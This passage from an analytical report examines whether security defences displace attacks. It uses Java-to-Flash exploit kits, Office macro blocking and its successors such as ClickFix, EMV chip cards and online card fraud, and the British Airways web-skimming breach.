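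The Java rate fell from 1.0 percent at the end of 2013 to 0.35 percent a year later. Flash encounters stayed "mostly stable" in the second half of 2014, according to Batchelder and colleagues, even as Java's share of malicious objects collapsed. No single Flash exploit reached more than 0.012 percent of computers in any quarter of that year, or more than 0.035 percent in 2015. Any increase in a single Flash exploit was far smaller than the 0.65 percentage points that Java had lost. In late 2015, when 99.2 percent of malicious objects were Flash files, Flash exploits made up less than 0.1 percent of all malware encounters, as Anthe and colleagues report.

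Flash's share of recorded attacks soared while the recorded rate of attacks on it hardly changed, but that rate leaves out many attacks on Flash. When the security software recognised a page from an exploit kit, it recorded an encounter with the kit, whichever plug-in the kit was about to attack. Kits were by far the most common source of exploits, and their developers had clearly turned to Flash. Anthe and colleagues list nine newly discovered flaws that kits began to exploit in the first half of 2015, and all nine were in Flash. The Angler kit contained exploits for both Java and Flash, so its customers could move from one to the other without changing supplier or purpose. This case therefore meets the test of involving the same attackers or the same aim better than most cases in software do.

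Kit encounters are thus the better guide to the total, and they didn't rise as Java attacks fell. Encounters with kits and similar malicious web code dropped by nearly a third between the second and fourth quarters of 2014. Kit encounters then fell by more than a third by mid-2015.

Combining the shares with these totals gives a rough estimate of how much moved from Java to Flash. The table scales the second quarter of 2014 to 100 malicious objects, 49 of them Java. Microsoft's reports don't include Flash's exact share for 2014, so the table uses assumed shares of 45 percent for the second quarter and 85 percent for the fourth, both consistent with the reports.

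| | Q2 2014 | Q4 2014, if the total stayed level | Q4 2014, if the total fell by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 49 | 10 | 7 |
| Flash | 45 | 85 | 57 |
| Other | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 67 |

If the total stayed level, Flash gained about as many attacks as Java lost, and displacement was complete. If the total fell by a third, Java lost 42 and Flash gained 12, so a little under a third of the lost attacks moved. The encounter data support the lower estimate, but Anthe and colleagues warn that they have their own bias, because they exclude attacks that Internet Explorer 11 stopped before the security software logged them. Some of the apparent fall could come from people switching to that browser. Partial displacement with a lower total seems most likely, but the data are too rough to estimate reliably how much was displaced.

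Kit encounters didn't keep declining, either. They rose by more than a third between the third and fourth quarters of 2015, around a year after Internet Explorer began blocking old versions of Java. That delay fits the idea of a work-averse attacker, but other things had also changed by then.

### Arrests and other rival causes

One of those changes came in July 2015, when intruders published the internal files of Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software. The files included working exploits for Flash. Netis, an exploit for one of the leaked flaws, later caused the largest burst of Flash attacks in Microsoft's data. It reached 0.27 percent of computers in the first quarter of 2016, many times the rate of any earlier Flash exploit, and had almost vanished by the second quarter. Adobe had fixed the flaw in July 2015, but plenty of computers still lacked the fix. With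 a free exploit available, attackers had enough reason to target those computers through Flash, whatever had happened to Java.

Flash attacks had surged before without any hardening of Java. Tom's Hardware's *Flash Exploits Jump 40 Times in Q2 2011* (2011) describes a far larger proportional increase at a time when Java was still the most attacked platform. An analyst who saw a similar jump in 2015 might therefore have been wrong to attribute it to the Java defences.

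The arrest of Blackhole's suspected author can't account for the sudden drop in Java attacks at the end of 2014, even though exploit kits relied heavily on Java at the time of the arrest. In October 2013, Russian authorities arrested a man they believed to be Paunch, who wrote Blackhole, and work on the kit stopped abruptly. But the share of computers that encountered Blackhole had already fallen from 0.88 percent in the first quarter of 2013 to 0.17 percent in the third, and it was still 0.17 percent in the quarter of the arrest. Other kits remained for rent. Angler's rate nearly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.04 percent, between the first and second quarters of 2014, and nearly half of all malicious objects were still Java applets eight months after the arrest. The arrest may have helped kits with a different mix of exploits gain customers.

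Russian authorities also broke up a cybercrime ring in June 2016, and some news reports linked this to Angler's disappearance that month. The arrests can't explain why Flash overtook Java, because that had happened long before. They could explain some of the fall in Flash's share to 69.3 percent in the second quarter of 2016, because Angler used many Flash exploits. But Angler's encounter rate had already dropped from 0.92 to 0.53 percent by the first quarter, according to Microsoft's report on the first half of 2016.

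Another possible explanation for the falling share of Java objects, though a less visible one, is that the software on visitors' computers changed. A kit matched its exploits to each machine, so it would have used fewer Java exploits as people removed Java or replaced old computers, even if no attacker changed the kit. None of Microsoft's reports separates this effect from that of the browser's block, and both would have protected the same people with old versions of Java.

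### The end of Flash and the rise in Chrome zero-days

Flash was getting harder to attack by 2016. Adobe had added new protections against memory corruption, and Microsoft found that exploit kits added fewer Flash exploits than in 2015 and took longer to do so. Several kits added exploits for Silverlight, Microsoft's rival to Flash, and pages with malicious Silverlight objects became more common. Microsoft predicted that attackers might leave Flash for other targets, much as they had left Java. It explained both moves by saying that exploit writers prefer whatever they think is easiest to attack, which is close to Böhme and Moore's model of the weakest link.

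Adobe announced in 2017 that it would retire Flash and ended support on December 31, 2020. Browser makers removed it around the same time. The main browsers had also dropped Java's plug-in, so an attacker who wanted to infect people through a web page now usually had to find a flaw in the browser itself.

Known zero-day attacks on Chrome did increase. Researchers detected none on Chrome or its close relatives between 2015 and 2018, but by 2022 Chrome's release notes mentioned flaws under attack often enough for Google to publish an explanation. Google thought attacks had probably increased and defenders were also detecting more of them. The Chrome team did not believe there had been no attacks in the earlier years, since some could have gone unnoticed. Without a reliable baseline, the timing test can't show whether attacks rose after Flash disappeared.

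Google gave four reasons. Most browser makers now announced when they knew that attackers were using a flaw, whereas many had once kept quiet. Browsers had also grown more complex, with access to files, connected devices and 3D graphics, and more code brings more flaws. Attackers had changed their focus, and they now needed more flaws for each attack.

The loss of Flash and Microsoft's January 2020 rebuild of its Edge browser on Chromium, Chrome's open-source code, both make a change in attackers' focus plausible. After the rebuild, one exploit could potentially reach users of both browsers, which would have made Chromium a better target even if Flash had survived. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because they took effect within about a year of each other.

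Some spies probably moved from Flash to the browser. They had used Flash zero-days against selected targets, including telecoms companies in the Middle East in 2016, and a browser exploit served the same purpose. Customers of exploit kits, by contrast, had relied on old flaws in plug-ins that people forgot to update. Chrome updated itself, and a new exploit for it cost far more than most of these customers could hope to earn back. They had cheaper options, such as emailing Office documents with malicious macros. The rise in Chrome zero-days is therefore weak evidence about where the mass attackers of the Java years went.

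The number of exploited flaws can rise even when the number of attacks does not, because each attack may require more flaws. Before 2015, Chrome could run pages from several websites in the same process, so an attacker who used a single flaw to take over that process might also steal a user's login details for a more sensitive site. Chrome then introduced Site Isolation, which puts different websites in separate sandboxed processes. An attacker now generally needs at least two flaws, one to take over the process that displays the page and another to break out of it.

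Suppose attackers run ten operations a year and each needs one new flaw. Someone who detected every zero-day would count ten. If the defence leads attackers to abandon four operations and use three new flaws in each of the other six, the count rises to 18, an 80 percent increase in zero-days despite a 40 percent fall in attacks. The effect is smaller when several operations share a flaw or when investigators recover only part of an exploit chain.

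Faster updates may also raise the count. Google cut the average time between fixing a flaw in Chrome's public code and delivering the fix to users from 35 days to 18. During that gap, an attacker can study the fix and attack people who don't have it yet. With a shorter gap, each discovered flaw is useful for less time, so an attacker who wants to keep attacking needs new ones more often.

Chains also spread a single attack over several layers. The last step often uses a flaw in the operating system, which analysts record under Windows or Android rather than the browser. Microsoft's list of zero-days from the first half of 2016 includes two flaws in Windows, and attackers used both as a second step, to gain more control after another exploit had got them onto the machine. If better sandboxes make such second steps more common, Windows zero-days will rise after the browser becomes harder to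 attack. In a table of flaws by product, attackers would then seem to have moved from the browser to the operating system, even though every attack still began with a web page.

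## Office macros: what replaced them after Microsoft blocked them

For former customers of exploit kits, emailing malicious Office documents was one of the cheaper options. The documents contained macros, small programs stored inside a file to automate tasks such as unmerging all the cells in a spreadsheet. Macros can also download and run other software, so criminals used them to install malware. Office has two kinds of macros. Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) macros work in Word, Excel and several other programs, while the older Excel 4.0 (XL4) macros date from 1992, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft is now disabling Excel 4.0 macros by default*.

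Office normally displayed a warning with an "Enable Content" button before running a macro in a downloaded file. Attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it, typically by claiming that readers couldn't see the contents otherwise. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) quotes two figures from early 2022 that suggest how well this worked. Malicious Office files made up 31 percent of the malware downloads blocked by Netskope, a cloud security company. Expel, which monitors companies' networks, found that 82 percent of incidents heading towards ransomware began with either a Word document containing macros or a zipped JavaScript file, though that figure combines the two.

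### What Microsoft changed

Windows adds a hidden label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet, such as browser downloads and email attachments. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the warning shown when someone opens a marked file with VBA macros no longer has an "Enable Content" button. To run the macros, the user has to open the file's properties in Windows and tick "Unblock". The block doesn't apply to Macs, to macros signed by a publisher the computer already trusts, or to files whose macros the user had enabled before the change. Companies could already switch on a similar block, so the new default mattered most to those that hadn't.

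Microsoft told customers in October 2021 that it would disable Excel 4.0 (XL4) macros by default. The rollout ran until July 2022 for customers on the slowest update schedule, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft to disable Excel 4.0 macro support by default*. In February 2022, Microsoft announced a block on VBA macros, which it included in a preview version of Office from April 12. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* recounts that Microsoft withdrew the block at the start of July after users complained, calling the withdrawal a "temporary change". General release began on July 27, and the last group of business customers got the block in January 2023.

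### From macros to containers and shortcuts

*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, a report by the email security company Proofpoint, has the most detailed figures on how attackers responded. It counts campaigns, which are sets of related malicious emails that Proofpoint's researchers have examined by hand. Between October 2021 and June 2022, campaigns with macro attachments fell by about 66 percent, while campaigns with container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175 percent. Of these, campaigns with shortcuts rose by 1,675 percent.

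A container is a file that holds other files, such as a RAR archive or an ISO, which is a copy of a whole disc. A shortcut, or LNK file, is normally an icon that opens a program, but an attacker can make one that runs malicious commands. The approximate monthly counts in the table come from Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite*.

| Campaigns using | October 2021 | June 2022 | Change |
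|---|---|---|---|
| VBA macros | Just under 70 | About 21 | About −70% |
| Containers and shortcuts | About 70 | Nearly 200 | Nearly +175% |
| Shortcuts alone | Under 10 | Just over 70 | +1,675% |

The percentage for shortcuts is so large because the starting number was very small. A rise from 4 campaigns to 71 would be exactly 1,675 percent. Attackers often put shortcuts inside containers, so the last row probably overlaps with the one above it.

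Containers helped attackers because Windows applied the Mark of the Web to the container but not to the document inside it, so Office still offered the button to enable macros. Attackers could also avoid Office by putting a shortcut or a program in the container.

Taken at face value, new container and shortcut campaigns more than replaced the lost macro campaigns. XL4 campaigns were almost as common as VBA campaigns over 2021 as a whole. If that was also true in October, a two-thirds fall removed about 90 macro campaigns a month, while container and shortcut campaigns rose by about 120.

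That result is open to doubt for several reasons. Some of the containers held macro documents, so part of the increase came from macro attacks delivered in a different way. Attackers trying several methods may also run more but smaller campaigns. And the counts don't reflect how many emails each campaign sent, which varies hugely. The group behind the Emotet malware sent over 25 million messages in 2022, more than twice as many as the next largest sender, according to Channel Post MEA. Its return to heavy activity in March 2022 was enough to produce a spike in Proofpoint's XL4 figures.

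### Moving before the block arrived

VBA campaigns had fallen by about 70 percent by June 2022, when only users of the preview version had the block, so attackers were reacting to the announcement. Sherrod DeGrippo, then Proofpoint's head of threat research, told Computer Weekly that attackers had started looking for ways around the block as soon as they heard about it. She saw no notable effect from Microsoft's three-week pause in July. If attackers had been waiting to see what Microsoft did, some should have gone back to macros then, although three weeks was a short time to do so.

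Some evidence suggests that macros weren't already in decline. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports nearly 700 VBA campaigns in 2021, or about 58 a month, so October's figure of just under 70 was above the year's average. Containers were already as common as VBA macros in October, but without earlier monthly figures it's impossible to tell whether their use was growing before the announcements.

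The attackers' speed fits Böhme and Moore's model, in which they switch at once, better than the delay of a year or more that Allodi and colleagues predict. Switching took little work, because putting a file in a container is far easier than writing a new exploit. Attackers who relied on email may also have had a reason to abandon macros early. Unlike the operator of an exploit kit, someone sending bulk email usually can't see which software the recipients have, so a method that will soon fail for many of them becomes less attractive to use on any of them.

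Attackers had almost stopped using macros by 2023. Proofpoint found that campaigns using them fell by nearly 66 percent between 2021 and 2022, and that they barely appeared in the first months of 2023. IBM's X-Force security researchers found a similar collapse with different customers and a different measure. The volume of spam emails carrying documents with VBA macros fell 93 percent in 2023 compared with the year before, with almost no activity after late March. But VBA malware still made up 5.8 percent of the downloaders (programs that fetch other malware) that the antivirus company ESET (2026) detected between December 2025 and May 2026.

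### OneNote and the next closures

In November 2022, Microsoft fixed the flaw that had kept files inside an ISO from receiving the Mark of the Web. CrowdStrike's *QakBot eCrime Campaign Leverages Microsoft OneNote Attachments* shows malicious ISO files declining soon afterwards in a public collection of suspected malware. Attackers turned first to malicious advertisements and manipulated search results, and then to OneNote, Office's note-taking program.

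Attackers embedded malicious scripts in OneNote files, hid them behind a picture of a button, and asked the reader to double-click the button. TechRadar's *Malicious use of Microsoft OneNote documents on the rise* reports that Proofpoint counted six such campaigns in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. Criminal forums soon carried advertisements for programs that generated these files. CrowdStrike predicted that Microsoft would act against OneNote files as it had against macros and ISOs, and that attackers would then change methods again.

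Microsoft blocked dangerous types of embedded files in OneNote in April 2023. IBM saw very little use of OneNote attachments by attackers after March and considers the block the likely cause. The drop seems to have started slightly before the block, as it had with macros.

CrowdStrike attributes the decline in ISO files to Microsoft's fix, while IBM thinks email filters had become better at blocking them, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to email a disc image. The fix explains the timing better, but filters could explain why ISOs stayed rare, making up only 3 percent of the malicious containers and archives IBM saw in 2023. IBM credits better detection on users' computers for a 96 percent fall that year in HTML smuggling, a technique in which a web page attached to an email assembles the malware inside the browser.

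The attackers then settled on links, placed either in the email itself or in an attached PDF. According to IBM, this is because companies can't block every message with a link or a PDF, although they could block disc images. Some attackers also went back to an old flaw in Office's equation editor, as work-averse attackers would. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in November 2017, but IBM saw it exploited more often than any other in spam documents in 2023.

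Until attackers turned to links, they had changed little except the type of attachment. If email attachments count as a single layer, the attacks had not moved between layers up to that point. How a company defines the layer matters when it decides what to protect, because a filter that inspected every attachment would have covered macros, ISOs and OneNote files.

### The same groups with new attachments

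The evidence about who the attackers were is better here than for Java and Flash, where it rested mainly on the use of the same exploit kits. Proofpoint tracks email criminals as numbered groups, and at least ten of these began using shortcut files after February 2022. Fifteen groups used ISO files during Proofpoint's study period, and more than half of those groups started doing so after January 2022.

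Researchers have followed the distributors of Qakbot, malware that often led to ransomware attacks, through nearly every step of the shift away from macros. According to Darktrace's *Qaknote infections*, they largely abandoned macros for HTML smuggling, exploited a newly disclosed Windows flaw in mid-2022, and adopted OneNote files soon after the method appeared that December. IBM saw two of the groups involved, TA570 and TA577, move on to links and PDFs. After an operation disrupted Qakbot in August 2023, TA577 began delivering other malware.

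These groups also try out techniques that others can then adopt without doing their own experiments. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TA570 and TA577 were the first to adopt HTML smuggling and that other groups started using it after October 2022. Proofpoint's 2023 review describes this as a general pattern in which one group adopts a technique and several more use it within weeks or months.

Emotet, a very large criminal operation, was an exception. Proofpoint described its operators as slow to adapt, and IBM still caught them sending macro documents in March 2023, more than a year after Microsoft's announcement. Emotet also complicates the 2023 figures because it was active only intermittently. When its operators stopped sending email, macro counts fell for a reason unrelated to the block.

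### ClickFix

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attacks Surge 517% in 2025*, Proofpoint first observed ClickFix in March 2024, about a year after OneNote attachments faded. In a ClickFix attack, a web page displays a fake error message or CAPTCHA. It tells the visitor to open a Windows system box and paste in text that the page has already copied to the clipboard. The text is a command that downloads malware. The user runs the command directly, without an Office document, so the macro block doesn't stop it.

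Several companies rank ClickFix first or close to it, but their measurements differ so much that they can't be combined:

- **Microsoft:** In the year to June 2025, ClickFix was the way in for 47 percent of the attacks that its Defender Experts service reported to customers, compared with 35 percent for phishing, according to Microsoft (2025).
- **ESET:** ClickFix detections rose by more than 500 percent in the first half of 2025, to nearly 8 percent of all the attacks ESET blocked. They rose by 108 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but remained below the early-2025 level.
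- **ReliaQuest:** Between December 2025 and February 2026, drive-by attacks, in which people pick up malware while browsing, accounted for 27 percent of the company's initial-access activity. Xiang (2026), in *What’s Trending*, attributes most of these to ClickFix. For March to May, SecurityBrief UK reports a figure of 14.9 percent for ClickFix itself.
- **Netskope:** ClickFix ranked first worldwide in the autumn of 2026, even though its prevalence was down 31 percent on the previous period, according to Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix*.

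ESET's figures imply that detections more than halved after the first boom before doubling again, so the two increases alone greatly overstate the growth. ReliaQuest's two percentages don't show a decline, because the first covers all drive-by attacks. Microsoft's 47 percent covers the customers of one monitoring service. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026) reports that phishing was the most common way in among the break-ins Cisco's response team investigated in early 2026, accounting for over a third of those with a known cause.

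ClickFix is much weaker evidence of displacement from macros than containers or OneNote files. It appeared about two years after the VBA announcement, when attackers had already used several other methods. Its aim is similar, since it mostly installs programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control. But its early campaigns targeted ordinary consumers, while the Qakbot groups wanted access to companies. Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) describes five separate clusters of activity and a fragmented set of users, with no single line of descent from the macro groups.

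The best argument for a connection is that ClickFix requires more effort from the victim. A macro needed one click on a familiar button, so fewer criminals would presumably have bothered with ClickFix if that button had still worked. But ClickFix reaches people through hacked websites, advertisements and search results, which email filters don't cover, and that would have been an advantage even if Microsoft hadn't blocked macros.

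Defences against ClickFix have already caused a smaller shift. Apple added a feature that warns users when they paste suspicious commands into Terminal, the Mac's command window. Attackers responded with web pages that open Script Editor, another built-in program that can run commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*. Switching took almost no new skill because the two programs are so similar.

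### Total attacks and the cost to attackers

It is still unclear whether the macro block reduced the total amount of malicious email. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* attributes a decline in email malware detections in 2022 to the block. But one of the company's counts, apparently of malware it hadn't seen before, rose from 2.5 million to 3.7 million that year. The block could have caused both changes if attackers replaced familiar macro documents with new kinds of file that security software didn't yet recognise.

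More recently, email attacks have fallen while ClickFix has grown. ESET's detections of malicious email and of spam each fell by at least 10 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. This is consistent with attackers moving from email to the web, but it came about four years after the macro block, and too much else had changed by then to attribute the decline to the block.

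The block almost certainly raised costs for the groups that develop new methods. Criminals had used macros for decades, but ISO files stayed popular as a replacement for only about a year and OneNote files for about four months. A method that took $12,000 to develop and test would cost $200 a month if it lasted five years, but $3,000 a month if it lasted four months. Proofpoint found that no single reliable technique had replaced macros by 2023, and that even experienced groups kept changing methods. IBM also saw attacks become more complicated. In one December 2023 campaign, the attack went through a redirecting link, a traffic-filtering service and four separate files before the malware arrived.

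Microsoft's block may have hindered less skilled criminals only temporarily. ClickFix kits sell for between $250 a month and $1,800 for lifetime access, according to Help Net Security's *ClickFix is changing the economics of social engineering* (2026). The price includes updates, and the more expensive packages also include ready-made fake pages. Buyers don't need to know how to write malware, and developers can spread their costs over many customers, as the makers of exploit kits did.

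None of these companies reports what share of recipients enabled a macro, opened a OneNote file or pasted a command, which would be the most useful evidence. ClickFix requires more steps, so a smaller share of people may fall for it. In 2024, Ryan Chapman, who teaches at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found it hard to believe that users would paste in malicious commands. He changed his mind when attackers began disguising the instructions as tests to prove a visitor is human, because people expect those tests to involve odd tasks. His threat-hunting team now finds ClickFix attacks every day, he told IT Brew in *The technical controls that stop a ClickFix*.

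## Payment cards: from shop terminals to online checkout pages

Payment card fraud is easier to measure than malicious email because banks and card networks record the amount of each fraudulent payment. When a country puts chips in its cards, researchers can use those records to compare the fraud that stops in shops with the fraud that appears online.

### How a chip stops copying

A card's magnetic stripe holds the card number and a fixed verification code. Sullivan explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* that thieves needed only a computer and a device that reads and writes stripes to copy stolen data onto another card. Payments with the copy looked genuine because the code never changed. Chip cards use a technology called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. The chip calculates a new code for every payment by combining the card's data with something unique to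 that payment, such as a serial number, and encrypting the result with a secret key. The bank that issued the card does the same calculation, compares the results, and rejects any code it has seen before. A thief who records one payment therefore can't use the recording for another.

Chips don't protect online purchases, because the shopper types the card number, the expiry date and usually the security code printed on the card, and these are the same for every purchase. Anyone who has these details can pay without the card. The industry calls their fraudulent use remote or "card-not-present" fraud, which also includes fraudulent orders by phone and post.

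In the United States, the card networks got shops to adopt chips by changing who paid for fraud. Before October 2015, the issuing bank normally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. After that, the shop bore it if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank still paid if both or neither had adopted chips, as Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed explains in a 2025 briefing. The networks had announced the rule in 2011 and 2012, which gave both shops and fraudsters several years' notice.

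### The first year in the United States

*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a Federal Reserve report (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018), gives the card networks' figures for the year the rule took effect and the year after.

| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| All card fraud | $7.07 billion | $7.48 billion |
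| In-person fraud per $100 spent in person | 12.17 cents | 9.34 cents |
| Remote fraud per $100 spent remotely | 15.45 cents | 18.71 cents |
| All card fraud per $100 spent | 13.55 cents | 13.46 cents |
| Chip payments' share of in-person spending | 3.2% | 26.4% |

Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion from 2015 to 2016, while in-person fraud fell by only $0.77 billion. Comparing these totals makes chips look more harmful than they were, because remote spending also grew. Dividing the fraud by the fraud rate shows that this spending rose from about $2.20 trillion to $2.44 trillion. At the 2015 fraud rate, that growth alone would have raised remote fraud to $3.77 billion, about $800 million less than the 2016 total. In-person fraud was about $880 million lower than the same calculation would predict.

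If chips caused both the fall in shop fraud and the rise in online fraud, about 90 percent of the prevented fraud moved online and the net saving was less than $100 million. Criminologists usually find far less displacement. The result fits the prediction that displacement is large when criminals have another way to get the same reward, since a stolen card number is useful both in shops and online.

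The estimate assumes that the remote fraud rate would have stayed level without chips, but it was already rising. On debit cards processed by networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it rose by 2.6 cents per $100 between 2013 and 2015. If remote fraud on all cards would have kept rising at that pace, the unexplained part in 2016 drops to about $480 million, or a little over half of the fraud prevented in shops. The true share could be lower still, because in-person fraud rates had also been rising before 2015, so chips may have prevented more than $880 million.

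It's also unclear how much of the fall in shop fraud was due to chips. Counterfeit fraud, the kind that chips are designed to stop, fell by only $430 million, and fraud with lost or stolen cards rose. Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years of data. They think that chips influenced the shift, and that fraudsters' growing skill online probably did too.

Shops usually pay for remote fraud, so the cause of its rise mattered commercially. Card companies denied that chips had made online fraud jump. Mark Horwedel, who ran a merchants' association, told American Banker in *Common knowledge was wrong* that remote fraud was rising partly because online shopping had grown and partly because remote fraud was the easiest kind left.

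### Debit cards after 2015

Later figures give less support for large-scale displacement. In another 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi found no surge in the remote fraud rate for ordinary debit cards after the switch to chips. On Visa- and Mastercard-type networks, the rate rose by less than 2 cents per $100 from 2015 to 2017, a smaller increase than in the previous two years. The Federal Reserve's 2016 figures include credit cards, which accounted for more than two thirds of card fraud that year. Both findings could be right if most of the displacement involved credit cards.

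Hayashi suggests two reasons why debit fraud didn't surge online. American shops, banks and card networks already had fairly advanced defences against remote fraud by 2015, whereas many countries that adopted chips in the early 2000s did not. American fraudsters also had less reason to move online. Cards kept their magnetic stripes, and many payments required no PIN, so a thief could still use a stolen card in a shop.

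On the same type of network, the counterfeit fraud rate fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but had risen to 9.1 cents by 2021. Chips handled nearly 90 percent of in-person debit payments by 2022, so a lack of chip terminals can't be the main explanation for the rise. Criminals were still copying magnetic stripes at cash machines and fuel pumps. If the chip on a counterfeit card didn't work, the terminal could fall back to reading the stripe.

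Hayashi's 2026 update for the Kansas City Fed, which uses 2023 data, puts counterfeit fraud on these American debit cards at 8.0 cents per $100. All in-person fraud on the cards came to 14.2 cents per $100, compared with 1.0 cent for debit and credit cards in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area. The fall in counterfeit fraud on the American cards was too small and too brief to account for a lasting rise in online fraud.

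Fraud across all debit transactions covered by the Federal Reserve rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023, according to Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025). This average can rise even if neither in-person nor remote payments become riskier, because spending can shift to the channel with more fraud. On networks like Visa and Mastercard, remote payments have a higher fraud rate, and their share of debit spending grew from 33 percent in 2011 to 61 percent in 2021.

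*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) examines the American switch to chip cards through chargebacks, which banks use to pass losses back to shops. Chargebacks can show who paid for fraud but not whether the same criminals moved online. *Payment card fraud*, a paper in the *Journal of Credit Risk*, concludes that chips reduced in-person fraud in the United States and Europe and that remote fraud became the dominant form in both. But remote fraud could have become dominant simply because in-person fraud fell, without any criminals moving online.

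### Britain's earlier switch

Between October 2003 and early 2006, Britain introduced chip cards that required a PIN. During the rollout, the payments industry association APACS said that chips had forced fraudsters online. *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (Pinsent Masons, 2005) reports that remote fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005. Total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million, so other fraud must have fallen by about £54 million. Even if chips caused the whole £20 million increase in remote fraud, that increase offset less than 40 percent of the fall in other fraud.

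Remote fraud then grew much faster, but so did online shopping. The table combines APACS figures from Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*, American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud* and MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* with Sullivan's fraud total for 2008. The fraud totals for 2001 and 2006 are calculated from the published growth rates.

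| Year | Remote fraud | Online spending | Fraud per £100 spent online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | £96 million | £6.6 billion | £1.45 |
| 2006 | £212 million | £30.2 billion | £0.70 |
| 2007 | £290.5 million | £34 billion | £0.85 |
| 2008 | £328 million | £41.2 billion | £0.80 |

APACS compared 2001 with 2008 and stressed that online spending had grown faster than fraud. That is true, but all of the improvement came before 2006. In 2007, the first full year after the switch, the rate of remote fraud relative to online spending rose by about a fifth. If the rate had stayed at its 2006 level, remote fraud would have been about £50 million lower that year. The fraud totals include phone and postal orders while the spending totals don't, so the rates are too high. The increase in 2007 is probably real, though, because phone and postal spending is unlikely to have grown faster than online spending.

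Some fraud also moved abroad. British cards still had magnetic stripes, so criminals used counterfeit copies of the cards in countries without chip terminals. According to Sullivan, counterfeit losses on British cards rose from £97 million in 2005 to £170 million in 2008. Counterfeiters could keep using the skills and equipment they already had, as car thieves had by stealing older cars. These losses fell after more of Europe had chip terminals.

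Remote fraud also fell after 2008, as more web shops adopted 3D Secure, a system in which the buyer's bank asks for a password or other proof of identity. Total British card fraud dropped from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011. France had a similar experience. Remote payments made up 61 percent of its card fraud in 2011 but only 8.4 percent of card spending, according to Sullivan. Its remote fraud rate fell sharply in 2016 and 2017 as banks and shops adopted stronger checks, according to *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019).

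Overall, the switch to chip cards seems to have reduced British card fraud relative to spending. Fraud fell from 14 pence per £100 of card spending in 2004 to 12 pence in 2008, according to The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact*, even though much of it had moved online or abroad. Card figures don't measure how much fraud moved to other kinds of payment. British losses from online banking fraud more than doubled between 2011 and 2017, and King suggests that bank accounts may have become easier targets than cards.

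### From stored numbers to the checkout page

Criminals who wanted card numbers for online purchases could steal them from a shop's server, where one break-in might yield the details of every past customer. Tokenisation makes such a theft much less useful. The shop's payment company keeps the real card number and gives the shop a substitute, called a token, for charging the customer again. A thief can't use the token to buy things elsewhere. The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, also bars shops from keeping the printed security code once the bank has approved a payment.

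But customers still have to type the real number at least once. In web skimming, an attacker adds a script to the checkout page that copies the card details, including the security code, as the customer enters them, and sends them to the attacker. The attacker can also tamper with a script that the shop loads from another company, such as a chat window or a visitor counter, because scripts normally share access to the page they run on. People in the industry often call these attacks Magecart.

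Tokenisation plausibly pushed thieves towards web skimming, because a skimming script captures the card details that the shop's server no longer stores. This is hard to check against the timing, since shops adopted tokenisation gradually. Chips could also explain the shift, because they made details copied in a shop less useful and so gave thieves more reason to steal details they could use online, whether or not shops stored them.

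### The British Airways breach

The best-documented case of web skimming began on 22 June 2018, when an attacker logged in to British Airways' network with the stolen password of an employee at a cargo contractor. The account had no second login step. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2020) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, the attacker then found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file and gained access to much of the network.

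On 26 July, the attacker reached log files containing unencrypted card details. The airline had stored these by mistake, because its developers had turned on a logging feature for testing and left it on when the system went live in December 2015. The system deleted each log after 95 days, but the remaining logs exposed about 108,000 cards.

In August, the attacker found the code for the airline's website and edited one of its JavaScript files. From 21 August to 5 September, the website sent a copy of each customer's card details to BAways.com, a site the attacker controlled. Bookings went through normally, so customers had no reason to suspect anything. The attacker's script was 22 lines long, according to the security company RiskIQ, as reported by Entrepreneur. The airline learned of the theft from an outsider and contained it within 90 minutes.

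The ICO concluded that the attacker had potentially accessed the data of about 430,000 people. For 244,000 of them, this included the name, address, card number and security code. The ICO fined the airline £20 million, after first proposing £183 million.

The same attacker therefore moved from stored card numbers to the checkout page within a few weeks. The airline had not forced this move by securing its stored data, since the logs were still readable. The script gave the attacker another way to get card details, and it could collect new ones until someone noticed. The breach also involved two layers, because the script stole card details in customers' browsers, but the attacker had to break into the airline's own systems to plant it.

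### How common web skimming is

One well-known breach is weak evidence of how many shops have skimmers, and automated surveys struggle to find them. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020) tested 1,203 shopping sites against the card industry's standard, using a tool that avoided crawling through their pages. A skimmer may be present only on the payment page, and reaching that page often means going through several others by hand, which makes skimmers hard to count. The study checked whether sites loaded scripts from outside sources. Such scripts could steal card details, but their presence doesn't prove theft.

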